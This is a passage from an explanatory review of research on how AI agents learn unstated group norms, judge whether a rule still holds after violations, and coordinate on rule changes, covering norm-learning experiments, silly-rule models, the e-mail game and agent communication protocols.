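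*LoSoNA* (Winiarek, Bilski and Jacniacki, 2026) measured how much a hint that an unstated norm might exist helps models follow it. Eight models read transcripts of 38 group chats whose members followed such a norm, such as answering yes-or-no questions with a single word, and then wrote the next message. Nobody in the chats punished anyone. With a plain prompt, the models followed the norm in 33.2 per cent of chats on average. When the prompt mentioned a possible repeated pattern or norm, the average rose to 46.1 per cent. Most of the gain came from Gemini 3.1 Pro, which rose by 47 percentage points to 84.2 per cent, and Claude Fable 5, which rose by 34 points to 81.6 per cent. GPT-5.5 hardly changed, and Mistral Medium 3.1 got worse.

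These figures are imprecise because they come from only 38 chats, and the judge was a version of Gemini 3.1 Pro. Still, the best models can evidently learn a norm just by watching others if they know to look for one. A missing hint can't explain the failures in the café, because the models there had to state the norm at every step and so knew to look for it. The evidence was probably easier to use in the chats, because the researchers had selected short transcripts that clearly showed the norm. In the café, the evidence was scattered over hundreds of moves.

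### Four ways to add a norm-learning module

To help the newcomer in the debate, the researchers added a separate component that rewrites each message before the newcomer sends it. They built four versions of this *normative module*:

| Module | How it works | Evidence it uses |
|---|---|---|
| Direct Edit | Rewrites the message to match the patterns in earlier conversations | Members' messages |
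| Infer + Edit | First describes the rule in a sentence or two, then rewrites the message to fit | Members' messages |
| Contrastive | Looks for what members' messages have and the newcomer's rejected ones lack | Members' messages and the newcomer's |
| Theory of Mind | Estimates what each member believes the rule to be, then combines the estimates | Members' messages and the newcomer's |

All four can improve on memory alone, but the results depend heavily on which model runs the module. Messages followed the rule an average of 68.5 per cent of the time with Gemma 4 31B, 35.8 per cent with Qwen3 8B and 34.5 per cent with GPT-5 Nano. Infer + Edit varied most, from 5.9 per cent with Qwen to 63.3 per cent with Gemma, probably because a wrong description spoils every later edit.

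The simplest module, Direct Edit, which doesn't require stating the rule, was the most reliable, at 61.4 per cent. The most elaborate, Theory of Mind, gained little from further reasoning about other minds. In a trial with six rules and Qwen3 8B, it followed the rule 20.0 per cent of the time, and 21.1 per cent when it was also asked what the members believed about the newcomer.

Rules that required one small addition were the easiest to learn. Messages included a required check mark 79 per cent of the time, but when they had to use the word "true" exactly twice, they did so only 6 per cent of the time, because a model has to keep track of the whole message to follow that rule. Other differences were unrelated to difficulty. With Qwen and Direct Edit, messages that had to begin with a made-up word did so 62 per cent of the time when the word was "gramblix", but less than 2 per cent of the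 time when it was "zorbax".

Some failures may come from the modules' instructions. The Contrastive module's editing prompt specifies plain text without special characters, yet about a third of the 48 rules require a symbol or an emoji. The researchers note that this module scored exactly zero on many rules, and this conflict could be one reason.

### Copying habits along with the rule

Members of a real group also do things that no rule requires. The researchers simulated this by giving individual debaters habits, such as using a star symbol or the made-up word "velmish". Nobody refused to answer a newcomer for leaving these out. Psychologists call copying needless actions *over-imitation*.

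Modules that followed the real rule better also copied the habits more, and many copied the habits more often than they followed the rule. The two modules that use the newcomer's rejected messages copied the habits somewhat less. In one debate, the rule was to include a lightning bolt. The Theory of Mind module inferred this rule but also concluded that messages must contain a star, the word "side" and "velmish", and it invented a purpose for each.

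Copying everything is a sensible strategy as long as it costs nothing. Suppose every message the newcomer sees contains a bolt, a star and the word "side". The rule could require any one of them, any two or all three, which makes seven possible rules. A message with all three gets an answer under every one of these rules, so the answer doesn't help the newcomer choose between them. If the newcomer leaves out the star and still gets an answer, that eliminates the four rules that require a star. If it then also leaves out "side" and gets an answer, only the bolt remains. Two experiments are enough, but none of the modules plans experiments. (Comparing the members would also help, because a habit that only one of them has can't be a condition for taking part.)

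The researchers then limited messages to 200 words and gave members long habits, such as opening with a fourteen-line sonnet. A newcomer that copied the sonnet had little room left for its answer. In a 2016 study by Stefanie Keupp and colleagues, preschool children copied fewer needless actions when copying had a drawback. The language models apparently didn't become more selective. Accuracy and rule-following both dropped for nearly every combination of module and model, and by more than half for Gemma 4 31B.

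The researchers conclude that the modules imitate indiscriminately. This is unsurprising for Direct Edit, which is prompted to make the message consistent with patterns in the transcripts, including sonnets. The result is stronger evidence about the other modules, which are prompted for a rule. Even for those modules, the test changed both the length of the habits and how noticeable they were. Long habits use more words, but they also stand out far more than a star and may have distracted the models from the real rule. Testing short and long habits under the same word limit would show which effect was larger.

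### Why the café test found less copying

The café researchers ran a similar check and found much less of a problem. They took eight norms on which GPT-5.6 Sol had a perfect record and gave all the other agents an extra habit that nobody enforced, such as pausing after every move. The model kept its perfect record on six norms but did worse on the other two, which both forbid the use of a certain door. In one case, it took the pauses as a sign that agents were queuing and giving way to each other, and missed the rule about the door.

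The two tests differ in several ways that could explain the contrast:

| | Café | Debate |
|---|---|---|
| **Model that infers the rule** | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5 Nano, Qwen3 8B or Gemma 4 31B |
| **Rules** | Eight the model had already mastered | Rules the models often failed to follow |
| **Sanction** | A red X at the moment of the violation | No answer to a whole message |
| **Copying a habit** | Takes extra steps or a detour | Usually takes a few extra words |
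| **What the researchers measured** | Success and stated beliefs | Every message that contained a habit |

The last row matters because a newcomer that paused after every move would still count as successful in the café if it reached its goals without a violation. The café test therefore shows that the habits seldom displaced the real norm, but not that the model didn't copy them.

The difference in sanctions probably matters too. A newcomer in the café that moves twice in a row and sees no red X learns at once that the pauses are optional. In the debate, a refusal shows only that something in a message of up to 200 words was wrong. A newcomer that hasn't found the rule yet gets the same refusal with or without the star. Nobody has varied these differences one at a time. Running GPT-5.6 Sol as a module in the debate would test the first difference, and a refusal that quoted the offending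 sentence would test the third.

### One fixed rule and one newcomer

Both tests are easier in some respects than coordinating in most real groups. Each has one rule, which stays the same for the whole run. The debate's members always comply, and in the café the only exception is a program that ignores the norm and receives a red X for every violation. Neither test includes a member like A, which honestly follows a ten-minute rule in a group where B follows a thirty-minute one.

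Each test also has only one newcomer trying to learn the rules. Two newcomers could mislead each other, especially if they copy whatever they see. In both tests, a violation always has consequences, so a newcomer that meets no objection can safely conclude that its action was allowed. If members sometimes let violations pass, a lack of objection could mean that the rule never existed, that nobody bothered to object, or that the group has stopped following the rule.

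## Telling whether a rule is still in force

Suppose twenty agents now share the pool of test machines. By watching the others, C has learned that nobody may take a machine until it has been idle for thirty minutes. Then A takes one after only twelve minutes, and C has to work out whether the rule is still in force.

### Four explanations for a violation

A may have made a mistake, perhaps because its clock was wrong. It may have had grounds for an exception, such as an urgent security fix that every member would allow. It may be the only member breaking a rule that the others still follow. Or the rule may have lapsed, and A did what many members now do. The act looks the same in all four cases, but C can expect to see different things afterwards in each.

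| Explanation | What A does later | What other members do | How bystanders respond |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Mistake** | Waits thirty minutes | Wait | Object, and A gives the machine back |
| **Exception** | Waits, except in emergencies | Wait, except in emergencies | Let it pass |
| **Lone offender** | Keeps taking machines early | Wait | Object |
| **Lapsed rule** | Often takes machines early | Often take machines early | Let it pass |

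An exception is easy to confuse with a lapsed rule because neither leads to an objection. To tell them apart, C has to judge whether A had a good reason. *PAVE* (2026), a design for language-model agents in simulated societies, breaks a similar judgement into parts. When an agent faces a red light, the model estimates how strongly others expect the agent to stop, what the agent would gain by crossing, and how legitimate the violation would be. A violation is more legitimate if obeying would cause harm, if the agent breaks the rule no more than necessary, and if it has no permitted alternative. In the examples given with the prompt, being in a hurry scores 12 out of 100 for legitimacy, and a fire some distance away scores 18. The agents in *PAVE* judge their own violations, but C could apply the same tests to A's.

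### Updating on a violation and on the response

To estimate the chance that a rule has lapsed, C can group mistakes, exceptions and lone offenders together as violations that happen while the rule is in force. The numbers in this example are invented. C starts out 80 per cent confident that the rule is in force. If it is, agents comply 95 per cent of the time. If it has lapsed, they still wait thirty minutes half the time, for reasons of their own. Bystanders sanction 70 per cent of violations if the rule is in force and 10 per cent if it has lapsed, since a few members may not have noticed the lapse.

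A violation is ten times as likely if the rule has lapsed (50 per cent) as if it is in force (5 per cent), so seeing one divides the odds that the rule is in force by ten. If a sanction follows, the odds are multiplied by 7, because violations are sanctioned 70 per cent of the time under a rule in force and 10 per cent under a lapsed one. If no sanction follows, the odds are divided by 3 (30 per cent against 90).

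| What C has seen | Odds, in force to lapsed | Belief that the rule is in force |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 4 to 1 | 0.80 |
| A violation | 0.4 to 1 | 0.29 |
| A violation, then a sanction | 2.8 to 1 | 0.74 |
| A violation, then silence | 0.13 to 1 | 0.12 |

The violation alone changes the odds by a larger factor than either response does, but how far C's belief falls depends on the response. It falls only from 0.80 to 0.74 if somebody sanctions the violation, but to 0.12 if everybody ignores it. The response is also evidence of what members other than A expect, while the violation is evidence only of what A did.

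*A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (2026) defines behaviour as normative if a conventional pattern of sanctioning encourages it or discourages the alternative. By this definition, a rule that most members break would still exist as a norm if they condemn breaking it, even though the rule is no longer in force.

A sanction is easier to interpret if the bystander names the rule. Naming the rule may also help enforcement. *Punish and Voice* reports that punishment accompanied by a message about the norm increased cooperation in a public-goods game, where players contribute to a common fund.

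C also has to keep track of who breaks the rule. Leaving responses aside, suppose A takes a second machine early. If C treats the two violations as independent, its belief that the rule is in force drops from 0.29 to 0.04. But suppose only habitual offenders violate a rule that is in force, and each member has a one in twenty chance of being one. If the rule is in force, A must be a habitual offender, so a second violation by A is certain, compared with a probability of 50 per cent if the rule has lapsed. The second violation therefore doubles the odds that the rule is in force, and C's belief rises to 0.44. The same violation by B would have lowered it to 0.04.

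If C knows that A was fixing a security breach, and that any agent would have taken the machine to do so, the violation is equally likely whether or not the rule is in force. C's belief should then stay at 0.80, and the bystanders' silence shouldn't change it either.

The calculation depends heavily on how often the group punishes violations. *Individuals adapt how they punish social norm violations through social observation* points out that metanorms, the informal rules about enforcement, vary substantially across societies, so a newcomer has to learn them too. In a lenient group that punishes only 20 per cent of violations of a rule in force, silence would lower C's belief only from 0.29 to 0.26. An agent that came from a strict group and still assumed that group's punishment rate would often conclude that a rule had lapsed when members were just being tolerant.

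The starting belief may also be out of date. According to *The seven troubles with norm-compliant robots*, a machine that learns norms from texts, such as children's stories, can pick up rules that people have since dropped. A high prior based on old texts isn't a serious problem if the machine keeps updating, since two ignored violations would bring even a belief of 0.99 down to about 0.10. But after just one ignored violation, C would need to see six acts of compliance before its belief was back above 0.80.

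### How silly rules reveal enforcement

If members rarely have reason to enforce a rule, C may wait a long time for evidence of whether it is still in force, and if the rule protects something valuable, finding out that nobody enforces it can involve a large loss. Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield (2018), in *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment*, argue that silly rules reduce this problem. They contrast silly rules with *important rules*, where one agent's compliance directly benefits another.

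Their example comes from the Awá, a hunter-gatherer people in Brazil. Awá men spend four or more hours a day making and repairing arrows, which they keep warm in smoke. On nine foraging trips in one season, they carried 402 arrows and used nine. A machine that learned arrow-making only from what makes arrows work would not keep them in smoke and would make far fewer. But these practices are rules, and the clearest evidence is that the others mock the one man who makes very long arrows with bright feathers.

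In the model, members of a group meet in random pairs, with one member as the potential victim and the other as a bystander. An outsider breaks the rule unless the bystander is a *punisher*, who always punishes violations. Under an important rule, the potential victim gains 1 if the bystander is a punisher and loses 1 otherwise. Under a silly rule, the potential victim gets 0 either way. Everybody knows the rules but not the share of punishers. Ignoring other losses, members gain on average only if that share is above one half. Before each meeting, a member can leave and get 0 from then on. A member who leaves never has a reason to return, because it learns nothing outside the group.

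A member's belief about the share of punishers is a beta distribution with two counts, α for punishers and β for non-punishers, and its estimate is α / (α + β). In the simulated groups, 60 per cent of members were punishers. Members of a stable group started with counts of 30 and 20. To simulate a false alarm, the researchers replaced these with 1.2 and 0.8.

Both pairs of counts give the correct estimate of 0.6, but the second represents only two observations. If a member with these weak beliefs meets one non-punisher, its estimate falls to 1.2 / 3 = 0.4, which gives it a reason to leave, although it may stay a little longer to learn more. With the original counts, the estimate would have fallen only to 0.59. The group can therefore lose members because of a few unlucky meetings, even though enforcement is as good as before.

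Silly rules give members more interactions to learn from, because the model adds these interactions to the important ones. The density, *d*, is the share of interactions that silly rules govern. At a density of 0.9, a member sees nine harmless tests of enforcement for every one in which a victim could lose something.

If members lost nothing by signalling that they will punish, more silly rules would always be better. In the proof, a member watches 1/√(1 − *d*) interactions, where *d* is the density, and then decides whether to stay. At a density of 0.99, it watches 10 interactions, of which 0.1 are important on average. At 0.9999, it watches 100, of which 0.01 are important on average. As the density approaches 1, the member can learn the share of punishers almost exactly with very little at risk.

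Silly rules are a waste when everyone already knows how well the group enforces its rules, because in practice a punisher loses some amount, *c*, each time it signals. With 60 per cent punishers, a member gains 0.2 on average when it is the victim in an important interaction. It is the victim half the time, so it gains 0.1 per important interaction. Suppose *c* is 0.02 and a punisher signals at every interaction. Without silly rules, it loses 0.02 per important interaction and comes out ahead. At a silly-rule density of 0.9, it has ten interactions for every important one, so it loses 0.2 and does better outside the group. In the simulations with confident members, groups with many silly rules collapsed quickly at this value of *c*, while those with the fewest kept their size.

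Silly rules helped groups survive after the false alarm when signals took little effort. Each group started with 100 members, and each unit of time allowed one important interaction on average. About 75 per cent of the groups with a silly-rule density of 0.9 still existed after 250 units, with an average of 50 members. The surviving groups with fewer silly rules lost most of their members before they stabilised.

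Silly rules also helped when members were right to worry that too few others would punish violations. The researchers lowered the real share of punishers to 40 per cent, so members lost on average for as long as they stayed. Most groups with many silly rules collapsed after a few units of time, while groups with fewer took considerably longer. The quick collapse was better for members because it ended their losses sooner.

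The argument holds only if a punisher punishes violations of every rule. If members stopped caring about feathers but still punished theft, an observer who relied on the silly rules would wrongly conclude that enforcement had broken down. In the model, members also see everyone's signals perfectly and treat the share of punishers as fixed, although it changes as people leave. The rules are common knowledge, so the model describes a member who is unsure whether the rules are enforced, not a newcomer like C who is still learning which rules exist.

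Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also ask what would happen if many machines, such as self-driving cars, joined a human group and ignored its silly rules. People in the group might then have fewer chances to see whether others enforce rules. The model doesn't settle this question, but it gives a reason to think that machines could weaken a group's important rules without breaking any of them.

### Silly rules as practice in punishing

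In *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement*, Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2020) tested silly rules on agents that had to learn everything, including how to punish, by trial and error. Eight agents at a time moved around a grid and collected berries, which came in 24 colours and were worth 4 points each. One colour was poisonous, but the poison took effect only after 100 steps. From then on, each berry the agent ate was worth 1 point instead of 4. The delay made it very hard for an agent to work out which berry had poisoned it.

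Agents could fire a "punishing beam". The user lost 20 points and the target lost 35. In some groups, eating the poisonous berry was taboo, and the other agents saw any agent that ate it change colour. An agent that hit one marked in this way received 35 points, a net gain of 15. In other groups, both the poisonous berry and a harmless one were taboo.

Agents learned to avoid the poison only when their group had a taboo, and they avoided it better with two taboos than with one. At first, groups with two taboos ate more forbidden berries and punished more than groups with one. Later, they ate fewer forbidden berries, even though twice as many kinds were forbidden. They also punished more accurately in the long run, while some groups with one taboo went back to punishing agents that had done nothing wrong.

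The extra taboo raised the group's total reward only in the middle of training. Köster and colleagues divided training into ten periods and found an advantage in the third and fourth that remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons. One reason the advantage didn't last may be that each justified punishment still reduced the group's total reward by a net 20 points. The abstract of the journal version, *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents*, makes the stronger claim that the additional taboo "further improves overall returns".

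The experiment supports the idea that silly rules can strengthen enforcement, but through a different mechanism. In the earlier model, members use silly rules to find out how many others punish. In the experiment, the second taboo gives agents more practice in spotting and hitting offenders, which carries over to the taboo that matters. The experiment did not test whether agents notice that a rule has lapsed.

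It also makes enforcement unusually easy. The environment sets which berries are taboo, marks every offender and rewards agents for punishing them, so punishing one offender earns almost as much reward as eating four berries. Most real groups offer no such reward. Köster and colleagues call it a clear limitation that the norms did not emerge by themselves.

### Rules that change by announcement

A group can also change a rule openly. In *Reasoning about Norms Revision*, Dell'Anna, Dastani and Dalpiaz (2018) classify such changes by comparing which courses of events break the old rules and which break the new ones. A *relaxation* permits some courses of events that were forbidden and forbids nothing new. A *strengthening* does the reverse. Any other change, such as switching which of two cars has to wait at a narrow stretch of road, is an *alteration*.

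In one example, a ten-kilometre road has a speed limit of 15 km/h and a €10,000 fine for speeding. The designer wants no car to spend more than 35 minutes on the road, but a car that obeys the limit needs at least 40. The designer could relax the rule by raising the limit to 20 km/h, applying it only in heavy traffic or ending it halfway along the road. Cutting the fine to €5 would have a similar effect, because more drivers would break the rule. An observer who knew only the original fine would see frequent violations and might wrongly conclude that the rule had lapsed.

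If the pool's rule is relaxed from thirty minutes to ten, an agent that misses the announcement won't break the new rule, but it will wrongly accuse others of violations. If the rule is tightened from ten minutes to thirty, an agent that misses the announcement will break it. Dell'Anna and colleagues present a preliminary analysis without experiments and assume that the system can detect every violation.

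People often change rules less tidily, by adding exceptions and contradicting what they said before. Olson, Salas-Damian and Forbus (2026), in *Reasoning and Planning with Dynamically Changing Norms*, give a logic for deciding which of a person's statements still apply. For private information, it assumes that sharing is forbidden unless the person has permitted it. A permission that covers the action then counts unless one of two things defeats it:

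- a later prohibition that is at least as broad as the permission;
- a prohibition made at any time that also covers the action and is either narrower than the permission or only partly overlaps with it.

Their examples involve a woman called Karli and her medical records.

| What Karli has said | Does the order matter? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Don't share my records. Later: you may tell my husband my prescriptions. | Yes | The permission adds an exception to the ban. |
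| You must tell my children about my health conditions. Later: don't share my records. | Yes | The ban cancels the earlier statement. |
| You may share my records. Don't tell my husband my prescriptions. | No | Sharing is allowed, except for telling him about prescriptions. |
| You may share my records. Don't upset my husband. | No | Sharing is allowed unless it upsets him. |

Olson and colleagues prove that the logic gives these results and never classes the same action as both permitted and forbidden. They also built the logic into a chat program called SocialBot, which answered correctly in all 1,536 artificial test dialogues. In one dialogue, Plato says he likes juice and soda, forbids the program to tell Socrates about his taste in drinks, and then permits it to share his taste in juice. When Socrates asks what Plato likes, the program declines to answer. The later permission does not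 override the ban because it covers anyone who asks, and so only partly overlaps with the ban.

Many people would probably take Plato's second statement as an exception to his first. The perfect score shows that the program follows the researchers' logic, not that it understands what people mean, because the researchers wrote the correct answers themselves. Their logic is cautious, which is reasonable for medical records but could leave an agent obeying a ban that its owner thought she had lifted. It also handles only one person's wishes at a time. The test covered a single action, sharing preferences, so it provides little evidence of how the program would work in a pool where several companies issue instructions.

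### When two rule systems look the same

C may have missed an announcement and have to judge from the members' behaviour alone. Watching them longer doesn't always help. Huang, Ruan and colleagues (2016), in *Normative Multiagent Systems*, describe customers who want goods from a supplier that can serve one customer at a time. The supplier serves them in a fixed rotation under one rule system and in the order they asked under the other.

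Suppose A, B and C all ask at the start, and each asks again as soon as it receives its goods. After the supplier serves A, A goes to the back of the queue, and A's next turn in the rotation also comes last. Both systems therefore serve A, B, C, A, B, C and so on. A newcomer that sees only who is waiting will see the same thing under either system, however long it watches.

An agent can tell a queue from a rotation if it can cancel a request. In a simplified case, the supplier has just served A, and the queue is now B, C, A. If C cancels and asks again, the queue becomes B, A, C. After B, the supplier will serve A if it uses a queue and C if it uses a rotation. C may lose a place in the queue, but it learns which rule the supplier uses, which it could not have learned by watching.

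Designers can also make rules easier to recognise. Huang and colleagues prove that if the rotation skips one customer each time, a newcomer will eventually identify the system, whatever actions the newcomer takes. An algorithm can check whether a set of rule systems has this property in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. It is much harder to check whether a newcomer could identify the system by choosing its actions well, because that problem is PSPACE-complete and nobody knows an efficient method for all cases.

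In both versions of the problem, the newcomer already has a list of the possible rule systems. The rules can also depend on circumstances; for example, a network may have stricter rules during a cyber-attack. A newcomer that arrives between attacks could easily conclude that the stricter rules have lapsed, when they only apply during attacks.

### How a mistaken belief can start an institution

An agent that believes a rule is in force tends to comply with it and punish violations, which gives others reason to believe it too. A group can therefore lose a good rule because its members doubt it without good reason, as in the false alarm above and the collective forgetting in Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's apple world. *Uncertainty, bias and the institution bootstrapping problem* (Anagnou, Salge and Lewis, 2025) examines the opposite case, in which agents wrongly believe that somebody enforces a rule.

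Each of twenty agents can free-ride, contribute 1 to a common resource, or contribute and also monitor the others. Each monitor makes five checks, and each punishment takes 1 from a free-rider, so with *m* monitors a free-rider expects to lose 5*m*/20. Contributors give up 1, so they do better than free-riders only if there are more than four monitors. An institution that would benefit everyone may never start, because the first few to join do worse than those who stay out.

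Anagnou and colleagues then made the agents misjudge the expected punishment. In one simulation, they multiplied it by random factors between a quarter and four. With two monitors, for example, a free-rider's true expected loss is 0.5. An agent that overestimates this fourfold expects to lose 2, so it contributes. An agent that underestimates it fourfold expects to lose 0.125 and free-rides, as it would have with an accurate estimate. With this noise, the institution needed fewer initial cooperators, and fewer still when the factors ranged from an eighth to eight, but it still needed some.

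The researchers call the noise unbiased because agents are as likely to underestimate the punishment as to overestimate it. But the average of a quarter and four is about 2.1, so agents' estimates are too high on average. This makes the result less surprising. It resembles their simpler finding that institutions start more easily when every agent overestimates the punishment by 50 per cent, and less easily when every agent underestimates it by 25 per cent.

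When the researchers instead added or subtracted a random amount, groups switched unpredictably between cooperation and free-riding. These switches could start an institution but also destroy one, so the agents would need more accurate estimates once they were cooperating. The model also assumes that the institution is good for everyone who joins. If the monitors kept the common resource for themselves, exaggerated fear of punishment could help keep them in charge.

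## Agreeing on which version of a rule applies

An agent can know that a rule has changed and still be unsure whether its partner knows. Suppose A and B normally wait thirty minutes before taking an idle machine, but a ten-minute rule works better in busy weeks. Only A's company learns in advance which weeks will be busy. When one is coming, A's program automatically sends B a message. Each agent's program then automatically confirms every message it receives, including confirmations, until one gets lost. Each agent then chooses its waiting time for the week.

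| | Ordinary week | Busy week |
|---|---|---|
| **Both wait thirty minutes** | 2 each | 0 each |
| **Both wait ten minutes** | 0 each | 2 each |
| **One waits ten, the other thirty** | −3 for the one that waits ten, 0 for the other | −3 for the one that waits ten, 0 for the other |

Waiting only ten minutes is risky because an agent that does so alone bears the loss from the jobs it interrupts. Waiting thirty minutes never causes a loss. Both agents know that 40 per cent of weeks are busy and that the network drops one message in ten.

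Rubinstein (1989) introduced this game in *The Electronic Mail Game*, with letters for the payoffs instead of numbers. *M* is the gain from matching on the right action (2 here), and *L*, which must be larger than *M*, is the loss from taking the risky action alone (3 here).

In a busy week, if an agent thinks its partner will wait ten minutes with probability *q*, its expected payoff is 2*q* − 3(1 − *q*) from waiting ten minutes and 0 from waiting thirty. It should therefore switch to ten minutes only if *q* is above 60 per cent.

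### Why more confirmations don't help

Liang (2022) sets out the proof in *Information and Learning in Economic Theory*, starting with the shortest exchange and moving on to longer ones. The proof assumes that A waits thirty minutes in ordinary weeks.

1. **B has received nothing.** Either the week is ordinary (60 per cent), or it is busy and the first message got lost (10 per cent of 40, or 4 per cent). B is therefore about 94 per cent sure that the week is ordinary, and waits thirty minutes.
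2. **A has sent one message and received no reply.** Either the message got lost (10 per cent) or it arrived and B's reply got lost (10 per cent of 90, or 9 per cent). The first is more likely, at 10 in 19 or 53 per cent, and in that case B waits thirty minutes. A's confidence that B will switch is at most 47 per cent, so A waits thirty minutes too, although it knows the week is busy.
3. **B has received that message and replied, but has heard nothing more.** By the same arithmetic, there is a 53 per cent chance that the reply got lost. A is then in the position just described and waits thirty minutes, so B does too.

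The same argument applies to every further message. After twenty confirmations, each agent still thinks that its last message probably got lost and that a partner who missed it won't switch. The agents earn nothing in any busy week, no matter how many messages they exchange.

They could do much better if each switched as soon as it knew the week was busy. In busy weeks, A would then earn 1.5 on average and B 1.8. But this habit is not an equilibrium, because if B follows it, A can raise its own average to 1.62 by waiting for B's reply before switching. That lowers B's average to 1.35, which B can raise to 1.46 by waiting for another confirmation, and so on, as each agent's caution gives the other a reason to be more cautious. Two companies could avoid this problem by installing the simple habit and preventing their agents from refining it.

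### Which assumptions matter

The result depends on how much an agent loses by switching alone. If it lost 1 instead of 3, it would need only 33 per cent confidence. A could then switch without waiting for a reply, and B could switch on receiving the first message.

*Faulty Communication* (Morris, 2000) reports that the problem persists when the timing of messages is more realistic, and in larger groups whose members meet publicly but never all at once. It may also persist when agents can choose whether to communicate.

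However, coordination depends heavily on the order in which information spreads. *Coordination in an email game without "almost common knowledge"* adds a mediator that informs both players in the same way, and finds that they can coordinate if messages get lost rarely enough for the payoffs at stake. In a simple version, the mediator sends A and B one message each, and neither replies. An agent that receives its message is 90 per cent sure that the other did too. This is well above the 60 per cent it needs, so it switches. The two fail to switch together only when exactly one message gets lost (18 per cent of busy weeks) or both do (1 per cent).

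*Common p-belief*, a weaker form of common knowledge that Monderer and Samet proposed in *Approximating common knowledge with common beliefs* (1989), explains the difference. A fact is common *p*-belief when every agent considers it at least *p* likely, considers it at least *p* likely that every other agent does too, and so on. When both of the mediator's messages arrive, it is common 90 per cent belief that the week is busy. In the e-mail game, the corresponding figure never rises above 47 per cent, however many messages arrive. Even if the network lost only one message in a million, the maximum would still be just under 50 per cent.

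Rubinstein's result therefore shows that a long chain of confirmations is a poor substitute for common knowledge or common *p*-belief, not that agents need full common knowledge to coordinate. *Beyond unison*, a paper on joint music-making, summarises the formal work as showing that common *p*-belief with *p* close to 1 supports nearly the same equilibrium behaviour as common knowledge. Liang gives a reason to doubt Rubinstein's intuition that many confirmations should be almost as good as common knowledge. If messages never get lost, there are only two possible situations and both agents know which one they are in, but any chance of loss creates an endless series of situations, and neither agent can tell its own from the next.

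### Agents that reason only a few steps ahead

The proof also requires agents that can follow every step of its reasoning. In *Depth of Reasoning and Higher Order Beliefs*, Strzalecki (2014) limits how many steps each player can reason and assumes that each player thinks its partner has a lower limit. He proves that, under fairly general assumptions about these beliefs, some finite number of messages is enough for players of every level to coordinate.

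Suppose the simplest agents switch as soon as they know the week is busy. If A expects such a partner, it switches once B has replied. If B expects this more careful A, it waits for one more message, and an A that expects this B waits for another. If every agent expected a partner exactly one step below itself, the number of messages needed would keep growing with the agents' sophistication. The number stops growing if even sophisticated agents expect mostly simple partners. Once an agent is more than 60 per cent sure that its partner would switch at a given point in the exchange, it needs at most one more message to switch as well.

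Experiments with people partly support this. *The Curse of Shared Knowledge* (2020) suggests that participants in a related game couldn't effectively tell a moderate depth of shared knowledge from common knowledge, and tried to coordinate when they had only the former. Strzalecki describes an experiment by Colin Camerer in which people playing a version of the e-mail game coordinated after a certain number of messages. As they repeated the game, the number they needed rose until they could no longer coordinate. Agents that train on thousands of rounds might well learn the same excessive caution.

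### Announcing the change to everyone

People usually avoid the problem by announcing a change where everyone can see that everyone else has heard it. *The psychology of coordination and common knowledge* (2014) tested this with a story in which a butcher and a baker profit from making hot dogs and buns only if both do so. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Uncommon Insights Into Common Knowledge*, about 10 per cent of participants took the risk of making their product when they learned the day's price privately, and just under half did when a messenger also told them something about what the other merchant knew. More did when a loudspeaker announced the price to everyone.

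*Recursive mentalizing and public salience in the perception of common knowledge* (De Freitas, Huang and Pinker, August 2026) tested whether people also draw the right conclusions about who knows what. Participants read about two people who saw an event, such as a car crash, in each other's presence. Participants were 87.7 per cent confident that the two knew about the event, and still 72.5 per cent confident about beliefs with six layers of "she knows that he knows". When asked whether beliefs of any depth would be justified, 63.3 per cent said yes. But 23.3 per cent also said yes when one person had learned privately that the other had seen the event, so some people assume common knowledge that doesn't exist.

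A program can't see who else is receiving a broadcast over a network. The broadcast resembles the mediator's two messages, since each agent may fail to receive it. It helps only as far as agents have good reason to believe that the others received it too.

### Naming the version before acting

A more direct method is to include in each request the version of the rule it relies on. *A Scalable Communication Protocol for Networks of Large Language Models* (Marro, La Malfa and colleagues, 2024) presents Agora, a communication system for agents that run on language models, which offers a way to do this. Agora uses *protocol documents*, plain-text descriptions of how to carry out a certain type of exchange. Agents identify each document by its hash, a short code computed from its text, rather than by a number assigned by a central body. If the text changes, the hash almost certainly does too.

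An agent sends the hash with its request. The receiver checks whether it has a routine, a small program for handling requests under that document. If it doesn't, its language model can handle the request, and can write a routine if such requests become common. When a routine fails or no document exists yet, the agents fall back on ordinary language, which they can also use to negotiate a new document. *A Technical Taxonomy of LLM Agent Communication Protocols* (2026) likewise describes agents in Agora as sharing or generating a message format before they exchange data.

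In the machine pool, A could attach the hash of the ten-minute rule when it asks B to release a machine. If B has only the thirty-minute version, it will not recognise the hash, and the agents will discover the mismatch before A interrupts a job.

This doesn't get around Rubinstein's proof, because B's reply can still get lost. But the companies can choose what happens when it does. If A takes the machine only after B has released it, a lost reply leaves the machine idle for a while but doesn't ruin anyone's job, so the agents no longer need to be sure that the last message arrived.

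Two agents can have matching hashes for a rule and still disagree about what it means. Suppose both hold a document that says "a machine that has been idle for ten minutes". A counts from the moment a job pauses, and B counts from the last time the job wrote to disk, so they come into conflict even though their hashes match. Hashes can also differ when the rules are the same, because correcting a comma changes the hash. A hash also doesn't show which of two documents is newer, so the text has to include this, for example by giving a date and the hash of the version it replaces.

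*Beyond Message Passing* (Yuan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) compares 18 agent protocols on three tasks: delivering messages, giving them a common format, and making sure that both sides understand them in the same way. Most protocols handle the first two increasingly well but offer little support for the third. If one agent tells another to book a flight to Springfield, Anthropic's Model Context Protocol and Google's Agent-to-Agent protocol can ensure that the message is well formed, but neither has a built-in way to ask which Springfield is meant. Developers therefore have to handle such questions in prompts and extra code for each application.

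Protocols from the 1990s and early 2000s, such as KQML and FIPA-ACL, tried to define the meaning of messages formally. According to Yuan and colleagues, they relied on hand-built vocabularies that were often too rigid for open-ended settings. A rule about idle machines could at least come with test cases, such as a job that paused at 2:00 and last wrote to disk at 2:05. Two agents that give the same answers for all the test cases may still differ on other cases, but they have compared how they apply the rule as well as its wording.

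### Building a common model

Two agents can both have the current version of a rule and still disagree because they model the situation differently. *Collaborative game specification* (Clifton, 2021) proposes that such agents report their models to each other, combine them, and use the combined model to reach an agreement.

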